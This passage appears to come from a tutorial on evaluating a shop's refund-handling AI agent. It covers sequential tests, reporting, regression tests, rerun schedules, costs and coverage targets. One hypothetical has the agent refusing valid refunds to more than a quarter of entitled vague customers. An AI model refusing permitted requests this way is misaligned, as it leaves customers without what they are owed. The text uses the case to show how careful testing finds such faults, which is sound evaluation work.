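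A sequential test can compare two possible success rates for an agent, 95% and 85%, by keeping a running total of the log-likelihood ratio. Each failure raises the total, making the lower rate look more likely, and each success reduces it. Testing stops when the total falls to −2.25, and the agent is accepted, or when it reaches 2.89, and the agent is rejected. These limits give roughly a 5% chance of rejecting an agent that succeeds 95% of the time and a 10% chance of accepting one that succeeds 85% of the time. An agent with no failures is accepted after 21 runs, while three failures in the first six are enough to reject it. A test with a fixed number of runs would need about 67 for similar error rates.

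### Reporting the results

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built. Readers therefore need to know what the set contained. The shop might report an imaginary result as follows, counting forbidden refund calls and disclosures as severe.

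| Group | Coverage | Severe failures | Lesser failures | 95% upper bound in expected use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined conditions | 16 of 16 situations; 160 of 160 pairs | 0 of 160 | 3 of 160 | None |
| Rules | 36 of 36 combinations | 0 of 180 | 4 of 180 | None |
| Attacks | 10 of 10 goals and channels | 0 of 100 | 1 of 100 | None |
| Expected use | 300 sampled conversations | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 | Severe 1.0%; lesser 2.1% |

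The overall pass rate for these results is 98.6%. Suppose, however, that all four failures in the second row were refusals of valid refunds to vague customers. Only 15 runs tested that combination, so the agent refused more than a quarter of the vague customers who were entitled to refunds. The 95% interval for the true share is wide, from 11% to 52%. Even so, this pattern is much more useful to the shop than the overall pass rate. The shop should confirm it with new runs, because it found the pattern only after looking through 36 combinations.

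Ten runs of one situation tend to resemble one another, so 160 runs of 16 situations provide less information about the agent than 160 different situations would. NIST's publication AI 800-3 uses a statistical model called a generalised linear mixed model to measure uncertainty in benchmark results, often more precisely than current techniques do. The shop has only 16 situations, so it can list the result for each instead.

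The full scores in the coverage column apply only to the lists the shop wrote, so the report should also say what the tests leave out. The 16 pairwise tests include only 160 of the 640 possible combinations of three values. The shop hasn't tested languages other than English, orders with several items, or conversations that resume the next day. A Spanish-speaking employee who reads about these gaps might point out that a fifth of the shop's customers write in Spanish.

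AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* suggests another place to look for gaps. It divides failures into component failures, coordination failures between agents, and disruptions to the business process. The shop's plan covers only the first kind. Because the shop has a single agent, it can ignore most coordination failures for now, but it can't ignore disruptions to the business process. For example, the warehouse might change its date format, or the bank might reject a refund the next day, and the result would be wrong even though every component still responded. According to AWS, teams miss these disruptions most often because they don't look like technical failures.

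### Adding a test for each fault

Suppose that after release the agent refunds a 38-day-old toaster because the customer said it was "last month's order". The shop could add that conversation to the suite and move on, but an agent could then pass by handling that one phrase correctly. It would be better to:

1. save the trace and repeat the conversation to find out how often the agent fails;
2. remove details one at a time until only those needed to cause the failure remain;
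3. write several tests around the cause, with different products, ages and phrases, including one where the refund is valid;
4. check that the new tests fail on the old agent and pass on the repaired one;
5. find out why the original plan missed the fault, and correct the list if something was absent.

The last step can improve more than one test. For example, if the cause was that customers describe dates loosely, "how the customer states the date" could become a sixth factor in the pairwise table.

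Intermittent faults are hard to catch with regression tests. If the original failure happened in one run out of 20, a test with five runs would have only a 23% chance of detecting its return. A 95% chance would require 59 runs after every change, which would be expensive. This is another reason to fix such faults in code where possible.

AWS recommends using each production incident to add a test, running the suite automatically after every change in behaviour, and reviewing it every quarter. AWS sells tools for this work, but the advice doesn't depend on them. The review should also remove duplicate tests, because five new tests a month with ten runs each would add 600 runs within a year, nearly doubling the suite.

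### When to run the suite again

Bhardwaj defines an agent as a prompt, tools, a model and the logic that connects them. Changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour, but some changes need less testing than others.

| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| The model or its settings | All four groups, with a new sample of 300 conversations |
| The agent's instructions | The 180 rule tests first, then everything before release |
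| Code inside a tool | Ordinary software tests, plus the rule tests that use the tool |
| A tool's description or the format of its replies | The same as for a change to the instructions, because the model reads both |
| A rule, such as 14 days instead of 30 | New specifications around the new limit, then everything |
| An oracle | No new conversations; score the saved traces again |
| The simulated customer | The rule tests on the old agent and the new one, to separate the two effects |
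| The customers, as after a launch in another country | A new sample of 300 conversations |

A small change to the instructions can make the agent break an unrelated rule. For example, telling it to be brief might lead it to stop stating the amount before it asks for agreement. The 180 rule tests would probably catch this, and running them first avoids the other 560 runs if the agent fails.

The 300 old conversations can still serve as regression tests, but they no longer support the 1% bound once the shop has used them to improve the agent.

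Reusing recorded traces can also save money. Bhardwaj argues that four of six kinds of test, including coverage and contract checks, can use them without running the agent again. If the shop discovers that its oracle never checked the amount, it can search all 740 old conversations for wrong amounts at almost no cost. But old traces can't show what a new model would do.

Unannounced changes are the hardest to handle. Bhardwaj describes an agent that routes 93% of support tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has updated the model. A daily test of 21 conversations, with an alarm at four failures, would have about a 90% chance of catching a drop that large on the first day. It would also raise a false alarm about once every 18 days, so an alarm should lead to more runs before anyone switches the agent off. Smaller drops take far more testing. Bhardwaj estimates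 that detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs of each scenario.

ISO/IEC likewise calls for periodically repeating the original model tests while a system is in use. For the shop, that means running some tests on a schedule even when it hasn't changed anything itself.

### What the plan costs

Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents per run. At that price, the 740 runs would cost $22. But Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent on a leading model can cost $5 to $15 per run, which would bring the total to between $3,700 and $11,100. A refund conversation is short and uses only two tools, so the shop's cost should be much closer to $22. Employees' time will probably cost more than the model does.

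Frequent changes make the higher prices hard to sustain. Running the full plan every week would take 38,480 runs a year, costing about $1,150 at three cents a run and at least $192,000 at $5 a run. A company with an expensive agent could test several changes together, although it would then be harder to tell which one caused a failure. Running each situation fewer times is usually safer than dropping whole situations, because even three runs can reveal a fault that happens every time.

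### When coverage becomes the goal

Once a manager sets a target of 100% coverage, the easiest way to reach it may be to remove untested conditions from the table of factors. Suppose the shop's pairwise suite has no tests of orders that already had a refund, so it covers 144 of 160 pairs, or 90%. If somebody deletes "already refunded" from the table, coverage rises to 144 of 144 pairs, or 100%, without any new tests, and the agent may still be paying some customers twice.

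Weak tests can have the same effect. A simulated customer who says "please" twice could count as insistent, and a run could count as a test of the 30-day rule even if the order tool fails before the agent can look anything up. Both would fill a cell in the report without testing much. The people who write the agent's instructions are under the most pressure to fill those cells, so it would help if someone else maintained the list and had to explain every deletion. That person could also keep some tests private, because the writers may otherwise fit the instructions to the tests.

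Dropping the target would probably be worse, because without a list the shop would go back to testing the cracked kettle and whatever else somebody happened to think of. A better safeguard is to occasionally delete one rule at a time from the agent's instructions, as suggested earlier for the 30-day limit, and check that the tests can still fail. Rerunning the three specifications where the deleted rule forbids a refund takes 45 runs, or 135 for all three rules. If every run still passes, the shop should find out why before relying on the coverage figure again.
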